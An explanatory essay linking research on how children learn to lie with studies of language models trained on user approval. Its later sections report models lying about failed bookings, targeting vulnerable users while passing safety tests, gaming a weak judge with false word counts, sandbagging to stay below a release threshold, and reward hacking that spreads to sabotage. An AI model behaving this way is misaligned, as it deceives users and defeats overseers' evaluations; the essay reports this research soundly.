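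According to Heyman, children who discovered deception kept using it consistently, but some children were still losing consistently after ten days. The slow group's 41% may therefore combine children who discovered deception late with others who never did.

The fastest learners scored highest on both theory of mind and executive function. Heyman describes the relevant part of theory of mind as understanding that others don't necessarily know what you know. This understanding also increased along with lying among the children Zhao and colleagues followed.

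The skills may also partly result from practice. The University of Toronto's *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits* describes an experiment with 42 children, about 40 months old, who did not lie at first. They hid a treat in one hand and kept it if the adult chose the other. The researchers taught half of them how to win by deceiving, and within four days these children did better than the rest on tests of executive function and theory of mind. Zhao and colleagues, who did not teach children to deceive, found that those who lied more at one visit later made more progress in understanding how beliefs affect emotions. So a child who starts the ten days without quite enough skill might gain more by playing.

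### Three-year-olds who keep losing

In other experiments, some children lost repeatedly and didn't change their answer. In 1991 Russell, Mauthner, Sharpe and Tidswell introduced the windows task. A child looks through the windows of two boxes and sees that one holds chocolate and the other is empty. She points to a box for an opponent to look in and wins whatever is in the other one, so she has to point to the empty box to get the chocolate. *Strategic Game Playing in Children Through the Windows Task* (Samuels and colleagues, 1996) reports that most of the three-year-olds in the original study pointed to the chocolate on every trial.

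Samuels and colleagues could not reproduce this. In their first experiment, they simplified the instructions in four versions of the task and kept the original wording in a fifth. They then ran a second experiment under exactly the 1991 conditions. Three-year-olds did well in both experiments, and their success was unrelated to their performance on theory-of-mind tasks. Several other studies did find three-year-olds struggling, so the difficulty is probably real but depends on details of the procedure.

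The difficulty doesn't seem to come from failing to understand deception. Russell, Jarrold and Potel (1994), in *What makes strategic deception difficult for children*, removed the opponent, so the child had nobody to deceive and only had to indicate where the treat was not. Three-year-olds still typically began by indicating the treat, and often kept doing so for 20 more trials. In a second experiment, the younger children's difficulty came from knowing where the treat was, whether or not they could see it.

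Poor self-control could explain this, because the child must hold back her knowledge of where the treat is. In *The Role of Inhibitory Processes in Young Children's Difficulties with Deception* (1998), Carlson and colleagues found that three-year-olds who could not deceive by pointing often managed it with an arrow or a misleading picture. The children did equally well with the arrow when they were anonymous, so shyness about fooling an adult was not the explanation. *Less Is More* describes a related task in which a child must point to two sweets to receive five. Three-year-olds did better when symbols replaced the real sweets.

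Alternatively, the children may have enough self-control but never think of the winning move. Simpson, Riggs and Simon (2004), in *What makes the windows task difficult for young children*, gave 40 children aged three and a half the standard task and a version in which they had to follow the winning rule but not discover it. The children had little difficulty following the rule, and the researchers found little evidence that the standard task requires much self-control. *Choosing between two objects reduces 3-year-olds errors on a reverse-contingency test* (2007) supports this explanation. Three-year-olds did better when the alternative to the treat was an unattractive object instead of an empty space. The improvement lasted after the experimenters took the object away, apparently because the children had found a strategy and kept using it.

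Both explanations may be partly right. In *The automated windows task*, Russell, Hala and Hill (2003) had children press a button beneath the chosen box instead of pointing. Three-year-olds then did as well as four-year-olds on the first trial, where they had to work out the winning move, but an age difference remained over the whole series of trials. Children have pointed at things they want since infancy, so a new response, such as pressing a button, may be easier for them to use in an unfamiliar way.

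### A worked example: starting at 1% and at 20%

A simple model of learning shows why finding the winning move matters so much. Suppose a child points to the wrong cup with probability p in each round. Whenever she does, she wins, and p then moves a tenth of the way towards 1:

new p = p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

When a child points to the cup that holds the treat, she loses the treat and p stays the same. One child starts with p at 1% and another with p at 20%.

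| | Starts at 1% | Starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first win | 100 rounds | 5 rounds |
| Chance of no win in the first 10 rounds | 90% | 11% |
| Chance of no win in 100 rounds | 37% | about 1 in 5 billion |
| Wins needed for p to reach 90% | 22 | 20 |
| Average number of rounds that this takes | 146 | 36 |

The children need almost the same number of wins, so the reward is about equally effective for both once it arrives. Nearly all the difference comes from waiting for wins. The first child's first win raises her rate from 1% to 10.9%, and her next win then takes about nine rounds on average. But in a ten-day experiment, she has more than a one-in-three chance of never winning at all. A child who starts at zero never changes, however large the treat, because reward can't strengthen a behavior the child never tries.

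The intermediate learners in the ten-day study don't fit this model. Together they played about 300 rounds on the first day without once misleading the adult, so their starting probability of doing so must have been around 1% or lower. At 1%, only 18% of them would have won at least once during the second and third days, yet on the fourth day the group misled the adult in 67% of rounds. A faster learning rate wouldn't make the model fit, because a child can't learn from winning until she has won.

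These children must have learned from something else, possibly their losses. With only two cups, a child who avoids the choice that just failed will immediately try the empty cup. They may also have thought about what the adult would do, which would explain why theory of mind predicted faster learning. The children who kept losing at the windows task apparently did neither.

The childhood evidence therefore predicts that reward alone can produce deception in a learner that already has the necessary skills and at least occasionally tries deceiving. But reward doesn't always have this effect, even in children. In *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, children from a community that had recently lived by hunting and gathering rarely deceived anyone, whatever the incentive.

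### Training a chatbot on approval

A chatbot is unlikely to have to learn deception from scratch, because its pretraining text contains many lies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what such a model would learn if its developer rewarded it for pleasing users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that initially behaved well in almost all their tests because of earlier safety training.

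In each round of training, the model held many conversations, which users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers took the conversations with the best and worst ratings and adjusted the model to make answers like the good ones more likely and answers like the bad ones less likely. The adjusted model then began the next round, and this continued until the ratings stopped improving. The adjustment method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), can learn from single ratings, while standard RLHF uses paired comparisons. KTO therefore suits the feedback that companies collect free of charge from users.

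Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct or GPT-4o-mini simulated the users and supplied the ratings. There were four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from it |
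| A user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot therapist | Supporting the harmful wish | To encourage the user |
| An undecided user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| A user asks about a political topic and reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the third setup is the least realistic because every simulated user who took the harmful advice had a good experience.

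The booking assistant most resembles a child in the hiding game, because both are rewarded when someone else believes something false. When the assistant tried to make a booking, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant mentioned the error and a thumbs-up if it said the booking had gone through.

After training, the assistant often reported that failed bookings had succeeded. This is a clearer case of lying than most, because the error message was in the model's input. The assistant also learned two less direct responses. Sometimes it acted as though it had never tried to book, for example by asking for more details, and sometimes it tried to discourage the user from taking the trip by asking, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

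These habits appeared within a few cycles, even though the model explored only through randomness in its word choice. The worked example suggests two reasons why a low starting probability did little to prevent them.

The first is the number of attempts. Williams and colleagues had 12,800 opening situations for the booking assistant. If it lied in 1% of conversations, one pass through them would produce about 128 lies that users could reward. A child with the same tendency might play for ten days without lying once.

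The second is that language allows intermediate steps. A child has to choose one cup or the other, but an assistant can describe an error clearly, mention it vaguely, leave it out or deny it. If each step earns slightly better ratings than the one before, training can move the model gradually towards a lie it would hardly ever have told at the start. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that KTO may be good at finding small changes in harmless answers that increase the reward.

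The model also had more to overcome than the children did. The hiding game is a contest won by misleading the opponent, whereas the chatbot's earlier training had discouraged the behaviour that now earned the most reward. Rewarding that behaviour undid some of the earlier training.

### Learning which users to exploit

Every simulated user in these first experiments could be won over by harmful answers. This is unrealistic for the chatbot therapist, because many people in therapy would rather hear a difficult truth than have someone approve of their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapist's users into two groups. Users in the first group had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes. Users in the second group were independent and rewarded good advice.

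When only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes while continuing to advise everyone else properly. In two situations that differed only in the user's character, the same trained model gave opposite kinds of advice. The users' backgrounds came close to labelling the victims, which may make the task look too easy, but the result also held when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

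This follows from the reward, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of 98% of users and encouraging nobody would lose the other 2%, so a model scores highest if it can tell the two groups apart. The hiding game doesn't reward telling people apart, because the child plays the same adult in every round and always wins by doing the same thing.

Targeting makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are exploitable, an inspector who reads the model's conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of missing the exploitable group. Williams and colleagues also ran two standard public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as before training. Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often showed little change on these tests.

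Williams and colleagues also looked for signs of intent by having a model trained with 10% exploitable users write out its reasoning before answering. They gave it two descriptions of the same person. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even when the facts made that hard to argue, and it often showed a willingness to manipulate the user for that purpose. In rare cases it included a harmful aim without that justification.

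Training rewarded only the answers, but it also changed the justifications the model wrote before them. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people build elaborate arguments for what they already want to do. This change is weaker evidence of a plan to deceive, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

### Two remedies that partly failed

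Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every cycle. They added examples of good and bad answers from two public safety datasets, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. The chatbot therapist's harmful behaviour hardly decreased, but the model did better on the public tests. A developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

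This makes sense if the model learns separate habits for separate situations. It learned from the safety examples how to respond to the kinds of request they contained, but dependent users kept rewarding it for something else.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training, whatever the user's rating. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale, with conversations that scored above two removed. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the versions was clearly best.

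The filter stopped the booking assistant from learning to falsely claim that a booking had succeeded. The assistant learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at detecting. This may be more troublesome, because a traveller without a ticket eventually finds out, but one persuaded to stay at home because of the weather may never suspect anything.

In the therapist and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that were left. If the filter removes open encouragement to use drugs but keeps a warm remark that the user knows best, the remaining examples still train the model toward the same behavior.

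### Real people and later models

A simulation can show that a reward rule produces deception, which is enough to compare incentives, but not how many real users would reward deception or how strongly. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority would be enough to produce it, given the 2% result. They did not test real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and encouraging real people to take drugs would raise ethical problems.

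They point instead to an experiment with human raters, also from 2024, in which Wen and colleagues found that models became better after RLHF at convincing people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. This need not be deception. The booking assistant had received the error message, but a model that argues well for a wrong answer may not have the right one. Rewarding answers that look correct could make a model more persuasive even when it has no right answer to conceal.

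Paid raters are also harder to exploit individually. The model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so Williams and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger with users than it was with Wen's raters. That is plausible, but no experiment with real users supports it here.

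The 2026 KnownLieBench results are less alarming because training that favoured the company did not reliably increase lying. The results may differ partly because Williams and colleagues repeatedly rewarded the model's own latest attempts until its ratings stopped rising. Some newer models also rarely lied on KnownLieBench, which shows that commercial training doesn't have to produce behaviour like the booking assistant's.

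It is still hard to check in models whether more skilful learners learn faster, as they did among children. Williams and colleagues repeated their training with Gemma-2 models of several sizes, up to 27 billion weights, and harmful behaviour increased in these too. But they tuned the training less carefully for Gemma-2 than for Llama, so the results can't show whether a more capable model discovers deception sooner. A proper test would train models of different ability in the same way and count how many attempts each one needed to discover deception.

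## Punishing lies and rewarding confessions

When Williams and colleagues filtered out their booking assistant's false claims, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Parents who punish lies may run a similar risk. Suppose a girl breaks a window with a ball, denies it and gets a smack. She might be more careful afterwards, own up next time, or prepare a more convincing lie. Breaking a rule, admitting it and hiding it well are separate behaviours, and punishment can affect each differently. A parent who catches fewer lies can't easily tell whether the child is lying less often or has become better at it.

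### Two schools in West Africa

In 2011 Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in the same West African neighbourhood. According to the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011), teachers at one school routinely beat children with a stick, slapped their heads or pinched them in public, for offences as small as forgetting a pencil. Teachers at the other used time-outs and scoldings, and sent children to the principal's office for more serious offences. An experimenter who had grown up locally played the peeking game with each child.

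Most of the children at both schools peeked, so the beatings had evidently not taught them to leave a forbidden toy alone. But 94% of the peekers at the harsh school denied it, compared with 54% at the milder one, according to Carol Church, who writes for the University of Florida.

The experimenter then asked what the toy was. The liars from the harsh school were better at giving a deliberately wrong answer or pretending not to know, instead of blurting out its name. Talwar and Lee judged them as skilled as the six- and seven-year-old liars in earlier studies. The finding surprised the researchers, because children from punitive environments tend to lag behind in cognitive development.

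Talwar's explanation, which Trum quotes, is that a child who faces a beating might as well try lying, "but you'd better be good at it." If theory of mind were the only limit on how well children keep a lie going, a school's discipline should make little difference to three-year-olds. Perhaps a strong motive or plenty of practice helps some children learn to do it early. They may also have picked up a simple rule from older pupils, such as always saying "I don't know", which would protect them even if they didn't understand why it worked.

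Lee went further and called it "clear" that corporal punishment improves children's lying. A comparison of two schools can't establish that, because Talwar and Lee didn't decide which children went to which school. Parents presumably did, and parents who pay for a school that beats children may also hit them at home, or care more about obedience than other parents do. Comparing schools in the same neighbourhood removes some differences between families, but not these.

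The study also included only one school of each kind, so the effect of discipline can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the schools, including their teachers, lessons and older pupils. Separating them would require many schools of each kind, or a school that changed its discipline while its pupils stayed the same, rather than more children from the same two schools.

Even if discipline was the cause, the children at the harsh school could have become more habitual liars, or they could just have been more frightened of that adult on that day. A habit of lying would continue at home, but lying out of fear of that adult might not.

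Prodan and colleagues describe the research linking parenting to children's cheating and lying as inconsistent. In one study, college students who saw their mothers as less affectionate were more likely to cheat, while a more recent study of preschoolers found no association between parents' behaviour and cheating. The results may differ because the first study relied on students' views of their parents and the second on parents' reports about themselves.

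### Expected punishment and appeals to honesty

Random assignment avoids the problem of who chose which school, but researchers can't randomly assign children to beatings. Talwar, Cindy Arruda and Sarah Yachison used a mild threat instead, in *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015). They left 372 children aged four to eight alone for a minute with a toy behind them, and 251 peeked. The experimenter came back and gave one of six short speeches before asking whether the child had looked. Because the speech came after the chance to peek, it could affect only the child's answer.

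In these speeches, the experimenter told some children that they would be in trouble and told others, "If you peeked at the toy, it does not matter." She then made one of two appeals to honesty, or none. In the external appeal, she said she would be happy if the child told the truth. In the internal appeal, she said that telling the truth was the right thing to do.

Jones (2015), in *How to get kids to tell the truth?*, says the children were threatened with trouble for lying, whereas PsyPost says it was for having peeked. PsyPost's version is more likely, since the matching reassurance was about peeking. Jones reports lying rates for five of the six groups. Since 66.5% of all peekers lied, the rate in the sixth group would be around 87% if the groups were about equal in size.

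| Share of peekers who lied | Expected trouble | Heard that it did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | about 87% (inferred) | more than 85% |
| Internal appeal | 86% | 45% |
| External appeal | 60% | 35% |

Each group had only about 42 peekers, so each percentage could easily be off by 15 points. Still, the first row shows that taking away the threat of punishment made almost no difference by itself, which is surprising if children lie only to escape punishment. Maybe the children didn't believe the reassurance, or they minded disappointing the experimenter more than getting into trouble.

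The threat mattered when the experimenter also encouraged honesty. It seems to have completely cancelled the effect of the internal appeal, and this difference was statistically significant. The external appeal still had some effect on children who expected trouble. McGill University quotes Talwar's suitably narrow conclusion that a threat can make children less likely to tell the truth "when encouraged to do so."

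Older children were more likely to lie and better at keeping the lie going. When they told the truth, they more often did so because they thought it was right, while younger children wanted to please the adult. Brenneman (2014), in *You Want Students to Tell the Truth?*, adds that most of the children came from white middle- and upper-income families. He also reports that the researchers suspect an appeal works only before the child has said anything, because children who have already lied tend to stick to their story.

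Angela Evans, a psychologist who studies children's honesty with Talwar, makes a stronger claim in Brock University's *Brock research provides tips to reduce children’s lying* (2024). She says punishing lies has led children to lie more, because they are afraid of getting in trouble. That may be true, but neither of Talwar's two experiments tested it directly. A direct test would punish some children for lying, leave others unpunished and count the lies each group told later.

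The external appeal has also done much worse elsewhere. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (2025) tried a similar sentence on five- and six-year-olds at a kindergarten in eastern China, and only 5 of the 35 peekers confessed. In a separate part of the research, 3 of 36 peekers confessed after hearing a story about a man practising with his sword, so the appeal can't have added much.

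The prize may explain this. These children were playing the guessing version of the game, so a child who admitted looking at the toy could expect to lose the prize, and making an adult happy may not have seemed worth that. The experimenter also didn't say that peeking didn't matter. Differences between the two cultures may explain the result too, but nobody has varied the prize and the appeal in the same experiment to find out.

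### Seeing other children confess

Children can also learn the consequences of confessing by watching someone else confess. In an experiment published by Ma and colleagues in 2018, children watched a classmate confess and receive a reward. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* cites the experiment as evidence that children become more honest after seeing others tell the truth.

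The observers may have expected a reward too, but children can also respond to other people's confessions without seeing any reward. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Messaging about descriptive and injunctive norms can promote honesty in young children*, studied 568 Chinese children aged three to six. Children who had cheated in a game were more likely to admit it if they had heard that confessing was typical, or that most other children approved of it. A classmate's example may therefore work partly by showing children what is normal, and the prize may matter less than it seems.

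### How a penalty makes lying pay

A little arithmetic shows why a harsh penalty might encourage both lying and skill at lying. Suppose a child has already broken a rule. She suffers a penalty P if the adult learns of it, and if she denies it, the adult finds out anyway with probability q. Lying then costs her q × P on average. Owning up costs her the full P, less whatever the adult's approval is worth to her, which we can call R. She does better by owning up when

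R > (1 − q) × P

If the adult discovers one lie in five, approval has to be worth more than 8 when the penalty is 10, but only more than 0.8 when the penalty is 1. A harsher penalty therefore means that more approval is needed to encourage honesty.

A harsher penalty also raises the value of lying well. If a child improves until the adult detects one in five of her lies instead of four in five, she saves an average of 6 points per lie when the penalty is 10, but only 0.6 when it is 1. On these figures, pupils at a harsh school have ten times as much to gain from practice as those at a mild one, which fits the pattern Talwar and Lee found.

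Suppose the adult adds a second penalty of 10 for lying. If the adult detects four lies in five, the child is better off confessing even without approval. If the adult detects only one in five, confessing is still better only if approval is worth more than 6. So punishing lies should work for adults who detect nearly every lie, but rather badly for other adults.

The sum can't explain why more than 85% of the children lied when peeking "did not matter" and nobody had appealed to their honesty. With no penalty or approval at stake, lying and confessing should have been equally attractive. Those children must have expected confessing to be unpleasant in some other way, such as being embarrassing.

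Penalties may still stop people from breaking the rule in the first place, and there is good evidence of this from older students. In *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, Dench and Joyce ran a randomised experiment on plagiarism. Announcing that they could detect it had little effect, but telling students that they had been caught and were now on a watch list cut later attempts by at least 65%. The researchers could count only the plagiarism they could detect, so the experiment is weaker evidence on whether any students found a safer way to cheat.

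Parents can reward a confession and still punish the misdeed. In Time, Talwar gives the example of a child who breaks a vase with a ball and admits it. She recommends giving the child credit for admitting it, even if breaking the vase still has consequences. In the formula, this raises R but leaves P unchanged, so it works only if the child values the credit enough. A more generous arrangement would let the child keep whatever they gained by breaking the rule and also reward the admission.

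Given these results, penalties that depend on getting caught should favour concealment. Rewarding admissions should favour honesty, provided that the learner keeps the reward it has already earned when it admits something.

### A separate reward for the confession

OpenAI has tried something very close to the more generous arrangement. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes experiments with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's leading models at the time. After the model has answered a user, it receives a further message requesting a report on that answer. The report must list every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assess whether the answer followed them, and mention any doubts or difficult judgement calls.

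One reward model scores the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. Another scores the report only for honesty, and its score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheats on a task and admits it, it keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets a second one for the admission. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI devoted a quarter of the training to confessions and used separate examples for them.

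In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) liken this to an anonymous tip line on which culprits can report themselves, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of the crime. They also discuss the worry that a model able to fool the first judge could fool the second too.

Their example is a programming task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them. A model trained to score highly will learn the trick. Suppose it could also fool the confession judge half the time by denying the trick. Confessing would still score better as long as a true confession convinces the judge more than half the time.

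The table sets this out, counting each reward as one point and assuming, for illustration, that a true report convinces the judge 80% of the time. The last column shows what would happen if the model lost its first reward for admitting the trick.

| What the model does | Answer | Report | Total | Total if admission cost the first reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt and reports it truthfully | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
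| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With separate rewards, cheating and admitting it earns much more than the other options. Once admission is penalized, cheating and denying it becomes the best choice, even though the judge is as good as before. Adding the two scores simplifies OpenAI's method, which trains answers and confessions on different examples, but it shows why separating the rewards matters.

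The honest attempt does not win in either case. Because the first reward is unchanged, the reason for cheating remains, and OpenAI says that confessions expose bad behaviour without preventing it. In the terms used for children, the method addresses only the admission, not the rule-breaking itself.

A true confession should be more convincing than a false denial because the confessor can supply evidence. Barak and colleagues argue that a model that cheated can show exactly how, and that a judge can check one specific fault much more easily than it can search a whole answer for every possible fault. A child who has peeked can likewise prove it at once by naming the toy, whereas to deny it she has to pretend not to know what she has just seen.

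Penalising visible misconduct may teach a model to hide it, so the ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could become less reliable if developers used them to train away bad behaviour. Teachers and parents are also tempted to punish children who confess, because a confession is the easiest evidence to act on.

### A judge that was bad at counting

OpenAI tested its reasoning by giving both jobs to a weak judge, an older model that couldn't count very well. The model being judged had to follow a writing prompt while keeping each sentence to a set number of words. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef who was trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words.

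During training, the model learned that the judge would often accept "(12)" after a sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. In the English translation that OpenAI published, the chef's first "(12)" follows a sentence of eleven words. The model had written in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. So it was at least claiming precision it had no grounds for, whether or not it believed the number was false.

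As training went on, the weak judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. But the model's confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed.

This is the best support for the second half of the prediction. One model, working on the same tasks under the same poor judge, learned to mislead in its answers and to be truthful in its reports. Two different incentives would produce that split, but a general tendency towards honesty or dishonesty would not.

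Talwar and her colleagues also suspected that children tend to stick to a lie once they have told it, whereas the model confesses after it has already written "(12)" after the wrong sentence. A child who changes her story admits to both peeking and lying and can expect to be punished for both, but the model loses nothing by confessing. If the expected punishment is what makes children stick to a lie, they too might retract it once they were sure that doing so was safe. The 2015 experiment can't show this, because the researchers reassured the children before asking the question.

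Counting words is a favourable test, though. Once a confession identifies a sentence with the wrong number of words, even a weak judge can check it. Suppose a model has written a review of medical evidence and omitted three inconvenient trials. The model could easily deny this, and the judge might find the denial as convincing as the truth. OpenAI assumes that a truthful account is generally easier to produce than a convincing false one, and that assumption is weakest for this kind of misconduct.

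OpenAI also compared its model with one it had trained in the same way but without confessions. That comparison can show that the training has an effect, but not how much of the effect comes from rewarding honesty and how much from leaving the first reward untouched. Separating these would require a third model that earned the same reward for honesty but lost something for each admission, as in the last column of the table.

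### How often the model owned up

On tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model disobeyed and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misdeeds that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the cases and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

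*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 11 of 12 tests, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved, which is a low standard.

The article gives more detail on five tests for hallucination. The model invented something and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its inventions. But in another 11% of cases it "confessed" when it had invented nothing, which is about a fifth of the answers that contained no inventions. These figures are rough because the published shares add up to only 95%.

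The false confessions resemble those of the Polish toddlers. A model that confessed by reflex would look honest if we counted only the confessions that followed real wrongdoing. OpenAI's model confessed far more often after a hallucination than after a sound answer, so it wasn't confessing by reflex. Even so, an overseer who acted on every confession would waste a good deal of time on false ones.

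Training changed the model's confessions more when it had misbehaved than when it had behaved well. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat better version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions before training usually reported no wrongdoing or didn't mention the matter, and training made little difference. When it had broken an instruction, its confessions became much more likely to name that instruction, whereas before training they might have expressed only uncertainty.

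In one test, however, the model seemed to confess less fully after training. The test involved sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model learned that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail. The researchers read its reports and found that it mostly admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit.

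Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases, and perhaps they are. But developers would most want to know the motive. A boy who admits that he knocked over his sister's tower, but not that he meant to, has left out the more serious part. The model's confession may also have left nothing out, if the model had no clear access to its reasons for answering as it did.

OpenAI attributes nearly all of the missing confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is plausible, since a model can't confess to something it doesn't know is wrong. But a model that skilfully hid a fault would look much like one that had failed to notice it. With children, a camera records whether the child turned round, and the child plainly knows whether she did.

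### Whether a confession is more than a guess

A child who says "I peeked" is remembering something that the adult did not see. When a model reports on its own answer, it may only be rereading the text and guessing about it, as any other model could. For example, the model did not need to remember writing the chef's letter to recount its sentences and find that they were wrong.

If a second reading of the text catches an invented reference, the user benefits whether or not the model has any insight into itself. But such insight matters a great deal for questions about motives, such as whether a model failed a test deliberately, because the text may not contain the answer.

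Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model has more information than an outside reader. It uses the same weights that produced the answer, and it can draw on the internal activity behind that answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They leave open whether this makes its confessions any better, and propose to compare the accuracy of a model's reports on its own answers with that of its reports on another model's. If the two were equally accurate, the extra information would not be improving the confessions.

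Other research gives some reason to expect a difference. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which models had information about themselves that outsiders lacked, and their reports were causally linked to their internal states. It also describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. In adversarial tests, those models were more willing to admit to hidden objectives, a result that is harder to explain as careful rereading.

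The same work notes that OpenAI's confession training adjusts the weights that also produce ordinary answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that stay inactive while the model writes its main answer, so training them cannot affect that answer.

Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In several of OpenAI's comparisons, a monitor that saw only the confession did worse than one that saw this reasoning, although some of those tests were about the influence of a hint and involved no wrongdoing. In other cases the confession helped. Confessions also work when the model writes no reasoning, but because their format is fixed, a model may report truthfully on every instruction it lists and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

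## Giving permission to break the rule

Threats and rewards change what a child loses or gains by lying. An adult can also change the rule and say that lying is allowed in this game. In *The Permission Paradox*, Chadmen Tan, Xiao Pan Ding and Gail Heyman (2026) report three studies with 279 children in Singapore, in which this permission led to fewer lies. They had expected more, because children could then win without moral worries. Some AI developers now give models a similar permission during training, hoping that one bad habit won't lead to others.

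### Permission in the hiding game

Ding and Heyman had already run the ten-day version of the hiding game. This time each child chose ten stickers to play for, and the experimenter always lifted the cup the child pointed to. After some practice, the experimenter told about half of the children, "Usually it is bad to give someone the wrong answer." The experimenter then explained that this game's rules allowed both right and wrong answers, so "you can say whatever you want to win." The other children started the main game without hearing this.

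| Study | Children | Ages | Effect of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 3 to 6 | Fewer lies |
| 2 | 99 | 4 to 6 | No significant difference in the planned analysis, but fewer lies after allowing for how often each child lied in practice |
| 3 | 56 | 5 and 6 | Fewer lies, in an analysis that allowed for practice and that the researchers had registered in advance |

In *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission*, Hedrih (2026) reports that both groups lied between 60% and 80% of the time, in practice as well as in the main game. Permission therefore can't have changed the rate by more than 20 percentage points, or about two stickers in ten. The figures also mean that most children were already misleading the experimenter before anyone said it was allowed.

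The second study is the weak point because the researchers tried a new analysis after the planned one failed, and doing that sometimes produces an effect by chance. The third study avoided this problem by fixing its analysis beforehand. Allowing for practice is also reasonable, since the practice came before the permission, so permission can't have affected it. But 56 children is a small sample, and the researchers had dropped the three-year-olds after the first study because permission didn't seem to affect them. The finding is therefore best supported for five- and six-year-olds.

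It is less clear why permission had this effect. The researchers suggest that the word "bad" reminded children that lying is wrong. A child who had seen pointing to the empty cup as a clever move may have started to see it as a lie. The children may also have suspected a secret test of their honesty, since adults don't usually announce that wrong answers are fine.

Hedrih raises a third possibility, unrelated to morality. A child who hears that she may lie could conclude that the experimenter now expects a lie, and try to win by telling the truth. She would have to reason about what the experimenter expects her to do, which might explain why three-year-olds were unaffected. But the experimenter believed every answer, so a child who tried this lost a sticker each time and had good reason to stop after a round or two. The explanation would be more convincing if the effect of permission faded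 during the game.

Small changes to the game could distinguish between these explanations. If the word "bad" is responsible, the effect should disappear when the experimenter leaves out the first sentence. If children think their opponent expects a lie, it should disappear when somebody else gives the permission while the opponent is out of the room. And children who suspect a test should relax if no adult can see their answers. All three studies used the same procedure, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

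### How one bad habit leads to others

If models responded to permission as these children did, a developer could reduce cheating by allowing it. Developers who give permission are usually trying to solve a different problem, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

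Reward hacking can have the same effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, then went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. A small share of examples may be enough to start this process. *Countdown-Code* found that models picked up reward hacking when it appeared in as little as 1% of the examples, and that later reinforcement learning spread the misbehaviour beyond the original kind of task.

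Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model trained on insecure code tends to learn general misbehaviour, which fits the training examples better than a narrow habit of writing insecure code and is harder to disturb. The model can learn only the narrow habit if training also penalises it for changing in other ways.

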